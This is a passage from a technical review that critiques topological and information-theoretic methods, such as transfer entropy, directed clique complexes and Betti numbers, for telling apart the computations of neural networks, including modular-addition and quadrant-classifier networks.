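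Short recordings also inflate transfer entropy, because the estimate can't be negative and so random fluctuations push it upwards. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) derives this bias and shows that it grows as the number of time steps falls. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) shows that with enough data the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution when the true value is zero. If each neuron is either on or off and the history is one step long, two unrelated neurons have an expected transfer entropy of 1/N nats, where N is the number of transitions between steps. A 20-millisecond run with one-millisecond steps has 19 transitions, so the expected value is about 0.05 nats, or 0.08 bits. About one unrelated pair in 20 would exceed 0.16 nats. The approximation is rough for so few steps, especially if the neurons rarely fire, but the thresholds in the logic-gate experiment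 only run from about 0.4 to 0, so many of the connections could be noise.

By comparison, *Modular architecture confers robustness to damage and facilitates recovery* uses 15-minute recordings in bins of 20 milliseconds, or 45,000 time steps. It also expresses each transfer entropy as standard deviations from the average over all pairs, and keeps only connections at least two standard deviations above that average. This conversion cancels any common factor c. Real neurons can fire at any moment, and Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021) warn in *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* that dividing time into bins causes a high bias, and that the estimate may not approach the true value even with unlimited data. That criticism applies more to the mouse recordings than to the simulated networks, which run in discrete steps.

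A measure that considers two neurons at a time can also miss an XOR computation. Suppose that a neuron fires exactly when one, but not both, of two independent random neurons has just fired. If each of the two fires half the time, neither alone helps to predict the third, so both transfer entropies are 0 even though the pair determines the outcome. *Information Flows?* (2015) raises the related objection that transfer entropy can attribute an influence to a single source when that influence exists only in combination with the receiver's own past. Larger areas for XOR therefore can't be taken as a direct measurement of the XOR computation. Multivariate transfer entropy would be a better choice for such joint effects. In *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator*, Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025) use it to find groups of sources for each neuron.

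The logic-gate result comes from one trained network. The 4,096 runs contain only 12 different inputs (four pairs of bits for each of three functions), repeated with different random spikes. Each function also has its own selector input with its own learned weights. If training happened to give the XOR selector larger weights, XOR runs would have more activity for a reason unrelated to complexity, and AND might have the largest area with another seed. Peek and colleagues did not repeat the training with other seeds or use a null model. They also mention that Wasserstein distances, which compare persistence diagrams by matching their points, recover the order of the noise levels, but they don't report the distances.

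AND, OR and XOR all used the same frozen weights, so a graph of the weights would have been identical for all three. The experiment gives some evidence that directed invariants of activity differ between tasks within a single network. It can't show whether they distinguish two learned algorithms, because it never compares two networks.

### Two algorithms for one task

A stricter test needs networks that solve the same task in different ways. The best-studied candidate is modular addition, in which a network is given two whole numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p = 12, and three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and identified two algorithms.

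Both algorithms place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, the frequency. The clock algorithm then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, as in

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest at the correct remainder.

The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. Their midpoint is

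cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs whose sums have the same remainder lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, which divides the circle like a pizza cut. This requires an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily, instead of a multiplication. The score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), where the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by combining several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

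Two measures help tell the pizza and clock algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs' representations. It was 99.37% for a typical pizza network and 33.36% for a typical clock network. The second, distance irrelevance, is low if the score of the correct answer depends strongly on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

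### Topological comparisons of these networks

Topological studies of these networks published in 2025 and 2026 examine the shape of representations, not directed cliques. Each input is a point, placed according to the activity it produces, and points that are close together are joined. Closeness has no direction, so the resulting complex is undirected. Its holes describe how the network arranges the inputs, whereas the holes in a directed flag complex describe how neurons connect or influence one another.

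Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied four network designs, again with p = 59. Two are transformers that differ in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input position contributes. According to Zhong and colleagues, the transformer with constant attention should learn the pizza algorithm, and the one with learned attention should learn the clock algorithm. The other two designs have no attention. One adds the representations of a and b, and the other places them side by side.

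Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained models with one, two and three layers, with 100 seeds for each. They grouped the neurons of each layer by frequency and used persistent homology to estimate the shape formed by all 59² = 3,481 inputs. A disc has Betti numbers (β₀, β₁, β₂) = (1, 0, 0), a circle has (1, 1, 0) and a torus, the surface of a ring, has (1, 2, 1). In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the design that adds representations mostly produced discs, and only the design that places representations side by side produced a torus. In later layers, the shapes moved towards a circle, which matches the arrangement of the correct answers.

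A short calculation explains the two shapes. Earlier work found that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are learned shifts. If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All neurons with the same frequency then depend on two quantities, the coordinates of the summed points, which fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons depend on four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which trace out a torus. The clock's sum of angles appears in neither case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both transformers use the same algorithm and that the clock circuit does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing individual neurons, finding that clock and pizza networks both approximate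 a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

Matching Betti numbers are weak evidence for this conclusion because different computations can produce the same shapes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also note that their method sometimes misses holes of small radius and reports a disc instead. The two transformers still differ in gradient symmetricity. Their values were 0.78 apart on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, which their table classes as a very strong difference, although neither of the older measures separates every pair of networks.

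Researchers still disagree about the labels "clock" and "pizza". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes them as two different algorithms, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) checks that its networks do not use the pizza computation.

Other topological studies follow the formation of a single algorithm. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the learned representations of individual numbers as networks move from memorising examples to answering new ones correctly. For transformers with p = 197, the persistence of the most prominent loop rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25. Shuffling at least 20% of the training labels stopped the transformers from learning the general rule and largely removed the link between loops and accuracy. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in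 Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also finds a lasting loop at this transition. But such a loop can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because both begin by arranging the numbers in a circle.

### What a directed test would need

Peek and colleagues' method can't be applied unchanged to these networks. A feedforward network gives each neuron only one value per input, so there is no time series from which to compute transfer entropy. Its weight graph is also acyclic, so edge direction doesn't change its Betti numbers. One option is to build an activity graph by suppressing neurons, as Bleher does. Another is to train spiking or recurrent networks on modular addition and establish which algorithm each one uses before computing its invariants.

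Clock and pizza networks also usually differ in their attention, so an invariant could separate them by detecting that difference rather than the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Near a transition, small changes in the settings or the starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns, so clock and pizza networks from that region would be much more closely matched in attention.

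Sager and colleagues provide a useful control for false positives. They trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on modular addition with p = 31. Standard training concentrated the computation in about 154 effective neurons, a count calculated from how evenly the outgoing weights are spread. When they rescaled the training signal to be the same size for every neuron, the count rose to about 254. The algorithm stayed the same, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

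An invariant that identifies algorithms should put these two kinds of network in the same class. Raw clique counts could easily fail to do this, because 254 neurons contain about 59 times as many groups of eight as 154 do. An invariant that passes this control might still fail to distinguish different algorithms. If it gave the same values for clock and pizza networks, it might be insensitive to the difference between their algorithms, or the two might be the same algorithm. Separating these explanations requires testing the invariant on networks whose computations are known to differ.

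## Do the invariants recover a computation that is known in advance?

Clock and pizza networks are a difficult test because researchers still disagree about what those networks compute. Bleher avoids this problem by choosing the weights of two small classifiers by hand. He then compares them with trained and untrained networks of the same shape. Each network takes a point (x, y) with coordinates between −3 and 3, passes it through two hidden layers of ReLU neurons, and assigns it to one of the four quadrants of the plane.

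### Two networks with a known design

The first network is monosemantic, meaning that each first-layer neuron responds to a single feature. These neurons, R, L, U and D, measure how far the point lies to the right, left, up or down, so R equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron for each quadrant, named UR (upper right), UL, DL and DR. UR adds R and U and subtracts 1.25 times each of L and D. For a point well inside the upper right quadrant, the only active neurons are R = x, U = y and UR = x + y. This network classifies every test point correctly.

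The second network is polysemantic because its first-layer neurons mix both coordinates. They are A = x + y, B = y − x and C = −x − y, each set to 0 when negative. The second layer contains their copies A′, B′ and C′, and a neuron E = 2 − A − B − C, also set to 0 when negative. E represents the lower right quadrant, which has no first-layer neuron of its own. The network is right for 86.6% of test points, and all its errors involve that quadrant.

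### From a moving input to a clique

Most ablation methods overwrite a neuron's activation, which can produce combinations of activations that no input would cause. Bleher moves the input instead. He starts with 128 inputs, usually ones the network clearly assigns to one quadrant, and builds the complex as follows.

1. Choose a group P of neurons and a target neuron q outside the group.
2. Move each input so that the active neurons in P fall at equal rates until all are at zero. If several movements would do this, take the smallest. If none would, take the closest approximation.
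3. Measure progress by s, the share of P's total activation that has disappeared. It runs from 0 to 1.
4. At s = 1, use a statistical test (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) to check whether the typical change in q exceeds a small margin, about 1% of q's standard deviation over the inputs.
5. If it does, and all the faces already belong to the complex, admit the directed clique consisting of P in order, followed by q. The procedure therefore begins with connections and works upwards one dimension at a time.
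6. Find the smallest s from which the effect remains significant all the way to s = 1. The clique's filtration value is this number or the largest filtration value among its faces, whichever is higher.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the active neurons in P with respect to the input, and let u be the direction in which these neurons all fall equally. The input moves with velocity J⁺u, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest suitable movement.

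The result can be smaller than the directed flag complex of the same connections, because every larger clique must pass its own test. The filtration order also changes, so that cliques with early effects enter first, regardless of the size of any weight.

The "typical change" in step 4 is the median of the averages of all pairs of changes. Suppose a share ρ of the inputs responds strongly and the rest do not respond at all. The median is then above zero only if more than half of the pairs include a responding input, which requires 1 − (1 − ρ)² > ½, or ρ above about 29%. The test will therefore miss an effect confined to a quarter of the inputs, however strong it is.

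### Connections in both directions

In the monosemantic network, the input (2.2, 2) gives R = 2.2, U = 2 and UR = 4.2. The smallest movement of the input that lowers UR is diagonal, down and to the left, and it also lowers R and U. This produces the connections UR → R and UR → U, although signals in the network only travel from R and U to UR. Lowering R moves the input left, which also lowers UR, so R → UR is present too. U stays the same during this movement, so there is no connection between R and U.

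The same reasoning applies to any two active neurons i and j. Let gᵢ and gⱼ be their gradients, the directions in the plane in which their activations rise fastest, with lengths equal to the rate of increase. As long as no neuron switches on or off, lowering neuron i by one unit changes neuron j by

−(gᵢ · gⱼ) / |gᵢ|².

The two neurons affect each other unless their gradients are perpendicular. R, U and UR have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which gives exactly the connections above. One-way connections appear when the target is initially inactive. For example, moving the input left eventually activates UL, but UL has no outgoing connections because an inactive neuron has no activation to remove.

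In causal reasoning, this kind of question is called a backtracking counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example in which Y = X + 1 and Z = X + Y − 1. At first X = 1, so Y = 2 and Z = 2. If Y is forced to be 3, X remains 1 and Z becomes 3. If the equations must still hold, Y may be 3 because X was 2, in which case Z = 4. Likewise, the connection UR → R means that the smallest movement that switches UR off also lowers R. It doesn't mean that UR sends R a signal.

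Backtracking usually has several solutions, and which one requires the smallest movement depends on the coordinates of the input. Suppose the monosemantic network received x + y and y instead of x and y, with its first-layer weights adjusted so that every hidden neuron still computed the same function of the point. The smallest movement that lowers R would then raise U, so R and U would gain a connection.

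### The handcrafted complexes and their Betti numbers

With inputs from the upper right quadrant, the first connections to enter the monosemantic complex are the reciprocal pairs R ⇄ UR and U ⇄ UR, at filtration values below 0.01. These match the designed computation. Later connections show where the inputs go as they leave the quadrant. R → UL enters at 0.17, when the inputs approach the boundary with the upper left quadrant, while UR → D enters only at 0.97 and UR → L at 0.98.

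Bleher does not report Betti numbers, but those of the handcrafted networks can be computed from his lists of cliques. The table gives these numbers for the complete complexes, including neurons without connections.

| Network | Inputs | Connections | Triangles | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | Any one quadrant | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Polysemantic | Upper right or lower left | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
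| Polysemantic | Upper left | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Polysemantic | Lower right | 12 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Polysemantic | Random points | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

No handcrafted complex has cliques above dimension 2, and the largest has 23 cliques, seven of which are single neurons. All the loops in the table are unfilled reciprocal pairs. An undirected complex would not have these loops, so direction affects the Betti numbers here. But the pairs mostly reflect overlapping gradients. For upper left inputs, the two loops are A ⇄ A′ and C ⇄ C′, each formed by a neuron and its copy.

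The polysemantic network gives the same complex, up to a relabelling of neurons, for upper left inputs and for random points from the whole plane, so no invariant of the complete complexes can distinguish these two sets of inputs. The triangles contain B and B′ in one case and A and A′ in the other. Filtration values can still differ. In the monosemantic network, the two early loops remain unfilled until late in the filtration, and the first complete pair of triangles, on R, UR and UL, enters at 0.84.

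For lower right inputs, testing every clique separately changes both β₁ and β₂. The directed flag complex of those 12 connections would contain 12 triangles, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 4. Bleher's complex includes only four of these triangles, so β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 0. The other eight fail the test because they require E to fall together with A, C or one of their copies. On these inputs, E = 2 − A or E = 2 − C, so one rises as the other falls and the inputs stay where they are.

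### Trained and untrained networks

Bleher trained one network of each shape, and the two networks reached accuracies of 99.7% and 99.9%. For comparison, he tested three untrained networks of each shape on the same inputs as the trained one. Their accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance. The table gives the total number of cliques in each complex, including single neurons. The Euler characteristics follow from Bleher's clique counts by dimension.

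| Hidden layers | Quadrant | Handcrafted | Trained | Highest dimension, trained | χ, trained | Untrained, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Upper right | 22 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 4 and 4 | Upper left | 22 | 220 | 4 | 4 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 4 and 4 | Lower left | 22 | 132 | 4 | 0 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 and 4 | Lower right | 22 | 38 | 3 | 2 | 10, 27, 58 |
| 3 and 4 | Upper right | 13 | 365 | 4 | 37 | 15, 10, 11 |
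| 3 and 4 | Upper left | 17 | 346 | 4 | 44 | 327, 10, 11 |
| 3 and 4 | Lower left | 13 | 87 | 3 | −9 | 30, 10, 7 |
| 3 and 4 | Lower right | 23 | 32 | 3 | 2 | 19, 23, 19 |

The trained complexes are always larger than the handcrafted ones for the same quadrant, but the untrained networks make it doubtful that this is a sign of distributed, learned computation. Five of the twelve untrained complexes with four neurons in each layer are larger than their trained counterparts. Two of the three untrained networks also have more cliques in total over the four quadrants (490 and 584) than the trained one (414). High dimension does not require training either, since three untrained complexes reach dimension 4.

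With three and four neurons, all twelve untrained complexes are smaller than the trained ones, though one comes close, with 327 cliques against 346. There is only one trained network of this shape, so the difference could easily come from its seed.

The gradient formula suggests a simpler reason why the handcrafted complexes are small. Many of the handcrafted neurons have exactly perpendicular gradients, which removes the connections between them. Random weights almost never give exactly perpendicular gradients in a plane, and there is no reason to expect training to produce them. Any two active neurons in an ordinary network would therefore tend to affect each other, whether or not the network has learned anything.

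The Euler characteristic follows a different pattern from size. It is 4 for two of the trained complexes in the table, although one has 24 cliques and the other 220. The largest trained complex has an Euler characteristic of 37. It has seven neurons, so β₀ is at most 7, and β₂ and β₄ must add up to at least 30, which means the complex has many holes in higher dimensions. Bleher gives only total clique counts for the untrained networks, so it is unknown whether training produced these holes.

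The choice of statistical correction also affects the trained results. Bleher used the strict Bonferroni correction. In the handcrafted networks, the cliques were the same with every correction he tried and with none, but in five of the eight trained complexes, removing the correction changed them. The lower left complex of the network with layers of three and four neurons grew from 80 cliques to 220, not counting single neurons. The whole increase came from six connections involving the same neuron. Because a clique needs all its faces, a few borderline connections can determine whether the procedure tests many larger cliques.

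### How the complexes depend on the inputs

The size of a complex does not show which cliques it contains. Bleher compares two complexes from the same network using a Jaccard distance. At each filtration value, he takes all cliques of two or more neurons that appear in either complex and calculates the fraction that appear in only one. He then averages this fraction over the filtration, so complexes with no cliques in common have a distance close to 1.

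He tested the distance on mixed inputs near the boundary between two neighbouring quadrants. The complex for these inputs should be closer to the complexes for those two quadrants than to the complexes for the other two. A random ranking would identify each pair correctly with probability 1/6. The distance identified all four pairs correctly in both handcrafted networks. In the monosemantic network, the distances to the correct quadrants were between 0.77 and 0.84, and the distances to the other quadrants were 0.997.

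Each trained network got three of the four pairs right. In the network with two layers of four neurons, the mixed complex for the boundary between upper right and upper left was closer to lower left than to upper right. In the other network, the mixed complex for the boundary between upper right and lower right was closer to both upper left and lower left than to lower right.

Comparing the average activations of the hidden neurons is much simpler and gives similar information about pure classes. Bleher did this using cosine distance, which is small when two patterns of activation have similar proportions. In the polysemantic network and in the trained network of the same shape, cosine distance ranked the six pairs of quadrants in the same order as the Jaccard distance. In the monosemantic network, cosine distance separated neighbouring quadrants from opposite ones, while the Jaccard distance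 was 0.996 for every pair. He did not try average activations on the mixed inputs, so it isn't clear that the cliques add anything there.

The Jaccard distance also relies on the neurons' identities, so unlike an invariant it cannot compare separately trained networks.

Small differences in the sample of inputs can also change the complex. The polysemantic network's complex for random points contained A → E and A′ → E but not C → E or C′ → E, even though swapping A with C and A′ with C′ is a symmetry of the network. By chance, 70 of the 128 points were on the side of the plane where A is active and 58 were on the side where C is active.

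For pure classes, Bleher varied how closely an input's output had to match the ideal output for its quadrant. The handcrafted complexes kept the same cliques over a fairly wide range, but the filtration was less stable. Between the strictest setting available and the one he used, some filtration values changed by up to 0.51, and 36% of clique pairs in one complex changed order. Betti curves and persistent homology depend on these values, so they could change even when the final complex does not.

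### Comparison with circuit discovery

Researchers also use circuit-discovery methods to look for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that accounts for a network's output on a task. Bleher compared his handcrafted complexes with three of these methods, one of them in two versions.

- ACDC works back from the output, replaces the signal on one connection at a time with its value on an altered input, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced it.
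- EAP estimates the effects of all these replacements together, by multiplying the change in each signal by the gradient of the loss. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it as a faster method.
- EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the altered and the original input, so that it can still detect an important connection if the gradient at the original input is zero. It comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

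These methods can only select connections that exist in the network, which in Bleher's comparison run from the first hidden layer to the second. Only 28 of the 68 connections in the eight handcrafted complexes run this way. The rest run backwards or within a layer. Bleher let EAP and EAP-IG keep as many connections as ACDC did, between three and ten out of 12 or 16. In 26 of the 32 comparisons, the method kept every connection it could share with the complex. A random choice of connections would do this with probability between 0.002 and 0.12, depending on the inputs.

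The methods also kept 103 connections that the complexes lacked. Of these, 68 start from neurons that are inactive on all the original inputs. Bleher's procedure cannot suppress such neurons, but they may be active on the altered inputs, which lie in other quadrants. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the two approaches use different inputs.

Agreement with these methods would be weak evidence on its own, because they often find different circuits in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found overlaps of only 0.28 to 0.60 between ACDC and EAP-IG circuits in five language models (1 means identical circuits). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeatedly resampled the inputs and found an average overlap of 0.56 between the resulting circuits. It tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit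 stable.

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it preserves the model's output when they replace the signals outside it. But in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits in language models and found that in 13% to 24% of cases, a standard faithfulness score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well above the other. Bleher did not test whether his complexes could reproduce a network's output. The handcrafted design gives a better check than any of these methods, and the earliest connections match it. The comparison with circuits, however, does not test triangles or larger cliques, which a circuit cannot represent.

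### Cliques and joint effects

Bleher wanted larger cliques to capture the influence of several neurons acting together. His test only asks whether suppressing the whole group changes the target, and one member might produce the entire change. To measure what the group adds, one has to subtract the separate effects. For two neurons, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction as

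effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

The triangles in the polysemantic network fail this stricter test. At the input (2, 2), A and its copy A′ both equal 4, and E equals 0. Suppressing A, A′ or both moves the input to (0, 0), where E equals 2. The joint effect on E is therefore 2, while the separate effects add up to 4, so the triangle (A, A′, E) reflects a single effect counted twice. All the triangles in this network consist of a neuron, its copy and E.

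Conversely, the clearest joint computation in either design produces no triangle. A point is in the upper right quadrant only if R and U are both active, but the triangle (R, U, UR) would need a connection between R and U, which is missing because their gradients are perpendicular. Of the three connections the triangle needs, the complex contains only R → UR and U → UR.

Larger models can have strong joint effects that Bleher's rule about faces would tend to exclude. Gong and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the three main components for this task lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup components took over. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. A completely dormant backup has no effect when removed alone,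 so it would have no connection to the target, and no clique containing both could be admitted.

Even a genuine joint effect does not prove that the network contains a mechanism acting on the whole group. *Is higher-order physics different?* (2026) notes that systems whose parts interact only in small groups can still show dependencies among larger ones. Bleher leaves open whether his larger cliques represent interactions and says that answering this requires a test comparing joint effects with individual ones. To find dormant backups or the missing triangle on R, U and UR, such a test would also have to drop the rule about faces. That rule keeps the computation manageable. When he varied the settings on the handcrafted networks, no dimension needed more than 104 tests, whereas eight neurons have 6,720 possible cliques of dimension 4.

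## Do the invariants change with training or predict what a network can learn?

Bleher measured each network only once, so a difference between trained and untrained networks could come from their starting weights. Measuring the same network repeatedly during training avoids this problem because the architecture and seed stay the same. But changes in the size of the weights or the level of activity can still alter the counts, regardless of what the network is learning. The invariants might also matter before training begins, if some wirings allow a network to learn more than others.

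### Pruning in Boolean networks

An early experiment used networks with no task to learn. In *The Topology of the Directed Clique Complex as a Network Invariant*, Masulli and Villa (2015) simulated about 500 neurons, each either on or off, in 50 layers of ten. Every neuron sent 3 to 10 connections to the next layer, depending on the simulation. Between 1% and 3% of the neurons belonged to two layers, which allowed some signals to return to earlier layers. The input neurons fired every ten steps. Any other neuron fired if the total weight of its active incoming connections reached a threshold between 0.8 and 1.4. A connection weakened if it repeatedly failed to activate its target, and disappeared when its weight reached the lowest level.

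The step-to-step change in the Euler characteristic almost exactly matched the number of connections that disappeared. This follows mostly from counting, because in a layered network without triangles, losing a connection raises the Euler characteristic by one. Only the few neurons that belong to two layers can create triangles. Masulli and Villa also found that the Euler characteristic of the active part of the network fell as more neurons became active. Counting explains this too, as long as each newly active neuron adds more than one connection.

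Masulli and Villa also found, more surprisingly, that the clique counts at the start were correlated with later activity. Across about 370 simulations in which at least 5% of the neurons became active, the correlation with average activity was 0.56 for triangles and 0.445 for four-neuron cliques. They suggest that cliques help activity to spread because they link their first and last neurons by as many routes as possible.

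However, the number of connections per neuron affects both quantities. With 3 outgoing connections, a neuron reaches any particular neuron in the next layer with probability 0.3, and with 10 it reaches all of them. A triangle needs three connections and a four-neuron clique needs six, so going from 3 to 10 multiplies the expected number of triangles by about 37 (1/0.3³) and of four-neuron cliques by about 1,370 (1/0.3⁶). It also raises the average input to a neuron, when the whole previous layer is active, from 1.1, which is close to the firing threshold, to 3.75, which is far above it. Masulli and Villa kept the size of the network nearly constant, but they did not report the correlation among networks with the same number of connections.

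### Correlated activity in image classifiers

*What does it mean to learn in deep networks?* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2019) tracked networks as they learned a real task, including LeNet, an early image classifier, trained on handwritten digits. Its activity graph joins two neurons if their activations across a set of training images are strongly correlated, positively or negatively. Correlation has no direction, so the cliques are undirected.

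Ballester and colleagues report that the total number of cliques of all sizes was small at first, when the network was underfitting, meaning that it had not yet learned even the training images well. The total peaked when the network generalised best to new images, then fell as the network began to overfit, learning details of the training images that do not carry over to others.

Corneanu and colleagues chose the correlation threshold to keep the graph's density near 0.25, so this result is better controlled than most. But according to Ballester and colleagues, this density is a share of the correlations above a preset minimum, not of all pairs of neurons. If training doubles the number of correlations above that minimum, the number of connections in the graph also doubles, which in a random graph with the same neurons would produce eight times as many triangles. The number of neurons can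 also vary, since the graph omits any neuron without a strong enough correlation.

In a second analysis, Corneanu and colleagues computed Betti curves over the whole range of densities, rather than at a single density, and recorded where each curve peaked. They trained VGG16, a larger classifier, on small colour photographs. Its peaks for β₁ and β₂ moved towards sparser graphs until epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), then moved slightly back while accuracy on the training images continued to rise and accuracy on test images fell slightly.

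LeNet's peak position was below 0.5 at epochs 0 and 4, reached 0.738 at epoch 8, then fell to 0.735 at epoch 20, 0.732 at epoch 30 and 0.702 at epoch 50. Corneanu and colleagues call these values densities, but if they are, LeNet's peak moved in the opposite direction from VGG16's. The two results agree if the values are correlation thresholds, because a higher threshold gives a sparser graph. Corneanu and colleagues propose stopping training when the peak reverses direction, which would require no separate validation images. The changes just after LeNet's turning point are small, though, so the rule needs testing on several seeds.

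Later work tried to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training and test data. *Computing the Testing Error Without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, 2020) used summaries of persistent homology. According to Ballester and colleagues, these were the average lifetime of the holes and the average midpoint of those lifetimes, and the method seemed to work in controlled image tasks. Ballester and colleagues then tested a wider range of summaries on larger networks from a public competition. They could not analyse every neuron, so they took a sample that favoured the most active. They found a correlation with the gap after fixing some of the factors that affect network depth. The same value may therefore mean different things in different architectures.

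Studies of a related question show that such patterns can depend on architecture. Using persistent homology, Naitzat and colleagues found that the shape of a set of inputs became simpler from layer to layer. When Wheeler and colleagues tried the same idea with a different measure of complexity, the shape became more complex in the early layers of an 11-layer network and simpler in the last ones. In a seven-layer network whose layers became narrower, the order was reversed.

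### Reinforcement-learning agents

The work closest to a test of directed invariants during training is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In work presented in 2023, Muller and colleagues computed directed and undirected flag complexes for the networks that control such agents. According to Ballester and colleagues, Muller's team drew a graph for each input.

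1. Multiply each weight by the activation of the sending neuron, and keep the connection if the size of the result is at least r.
2. Connect two neurons in the same layer if some neuron in the previous layer sends them signals that differ by less than d.

The second step creates all the triangles, and so all the holes above dimension 1. As described, its rule would connect every pair of neurons in a layer if the previous layer had even one silent neuron, because a silent neuron sends the same signal, zero, to all of them. The Betti numbers could then depend heavily on whether each layer contains a silent neuron.

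Direction can affect these Betti numbers only if the added connections run both ways or otherwise create cycles, instead of following a fixed order within each layer.

Muller and colleagues first studied trained agents as they acted. They computed Betti numbers up to dimension 3 at each time step and smoothed them over four steps. Changes in β₃ seemed to coincide with switches between actions, but the results for the lower dimensions were inconclusive.

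During training, complex environments seemed to produce more holes in higher dimensions. Among agents with similar numbers of neurons, those with higher Betti numbers near the end of training performed better. This comparison partly controls for network size, but the construction doesn't hold density or activity constant. If the weights grow while r stays the same, more connections enter the graph. A more complex environment also changes the agent's inputs and therefore its activity. Muller and colleagues also found that neurons in later layers were more strongly involved in the loops of the undirected complex throughout training, so this pattern probably comes from the architecture or the graph construction.

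### Regions of the input space

In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) computed Betti curves of a different object, the division of a network's input space into regions. For any input, some ReLU neurons are on and the rest are off, and inputs that produce the same pattern form a region. Within each region, the network is a linear function plus a constant. With two input values, the regions are polygons in the plane. Bosca and colleagues trained a network to predict an oscillator's motion from the time and the current position, and repeated the training 25 times.

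They built up the polygons in random order, adding first all the corners, then all the edges and finally the interiors. β₀ peaks when all the corners are present, so its peak is the number of corners, f₀. β₁ peaks when all the edges are present and none of the interiors are. If there are f₁ edges and f₂ polygons, the peak is

f₁ − f₀ + 1 = f₂,

because a filled square has Euler characteristic f₀ − f₁ + f₂ = 1. The peaks therefore contain only the numbers of corners and polygons, as Bosca and colleagues point out.

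These numbers changed with training. In one run, the peak of β₀ moved from 25% to 11% of the largest total number of cells (corners, edges and polygons together), and the peak of β₁ moved from 75% to 35%. Both shifts imply that the total fell to a little under half its maximum. Sudden rises in the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, coincided with changes in the cell counts. Bosca and colleagues interpret these as brief reorganisations of the network's internal representation. The network's size was fixed, and edge density has no direct equivalent here. However, counting the polygons would have shown the same changes without any homology, and the order in which the cells enter is unrelated to the task.

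### Every wiring of four neurons

The wiring of a network can also limit what it learns. Talpir and Schneidman (2026) tested this in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* by training every possible network of three or four neurons. Four neurons have 12 possible one-way connections, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 directed graphs. The tasks were all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 16 possible input combinations.

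Each input bit sets the starting state of one neuron. The network then runs for three steps, updating every neuron by

xⱼ(t + 1) = σ(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) + bⱼ),

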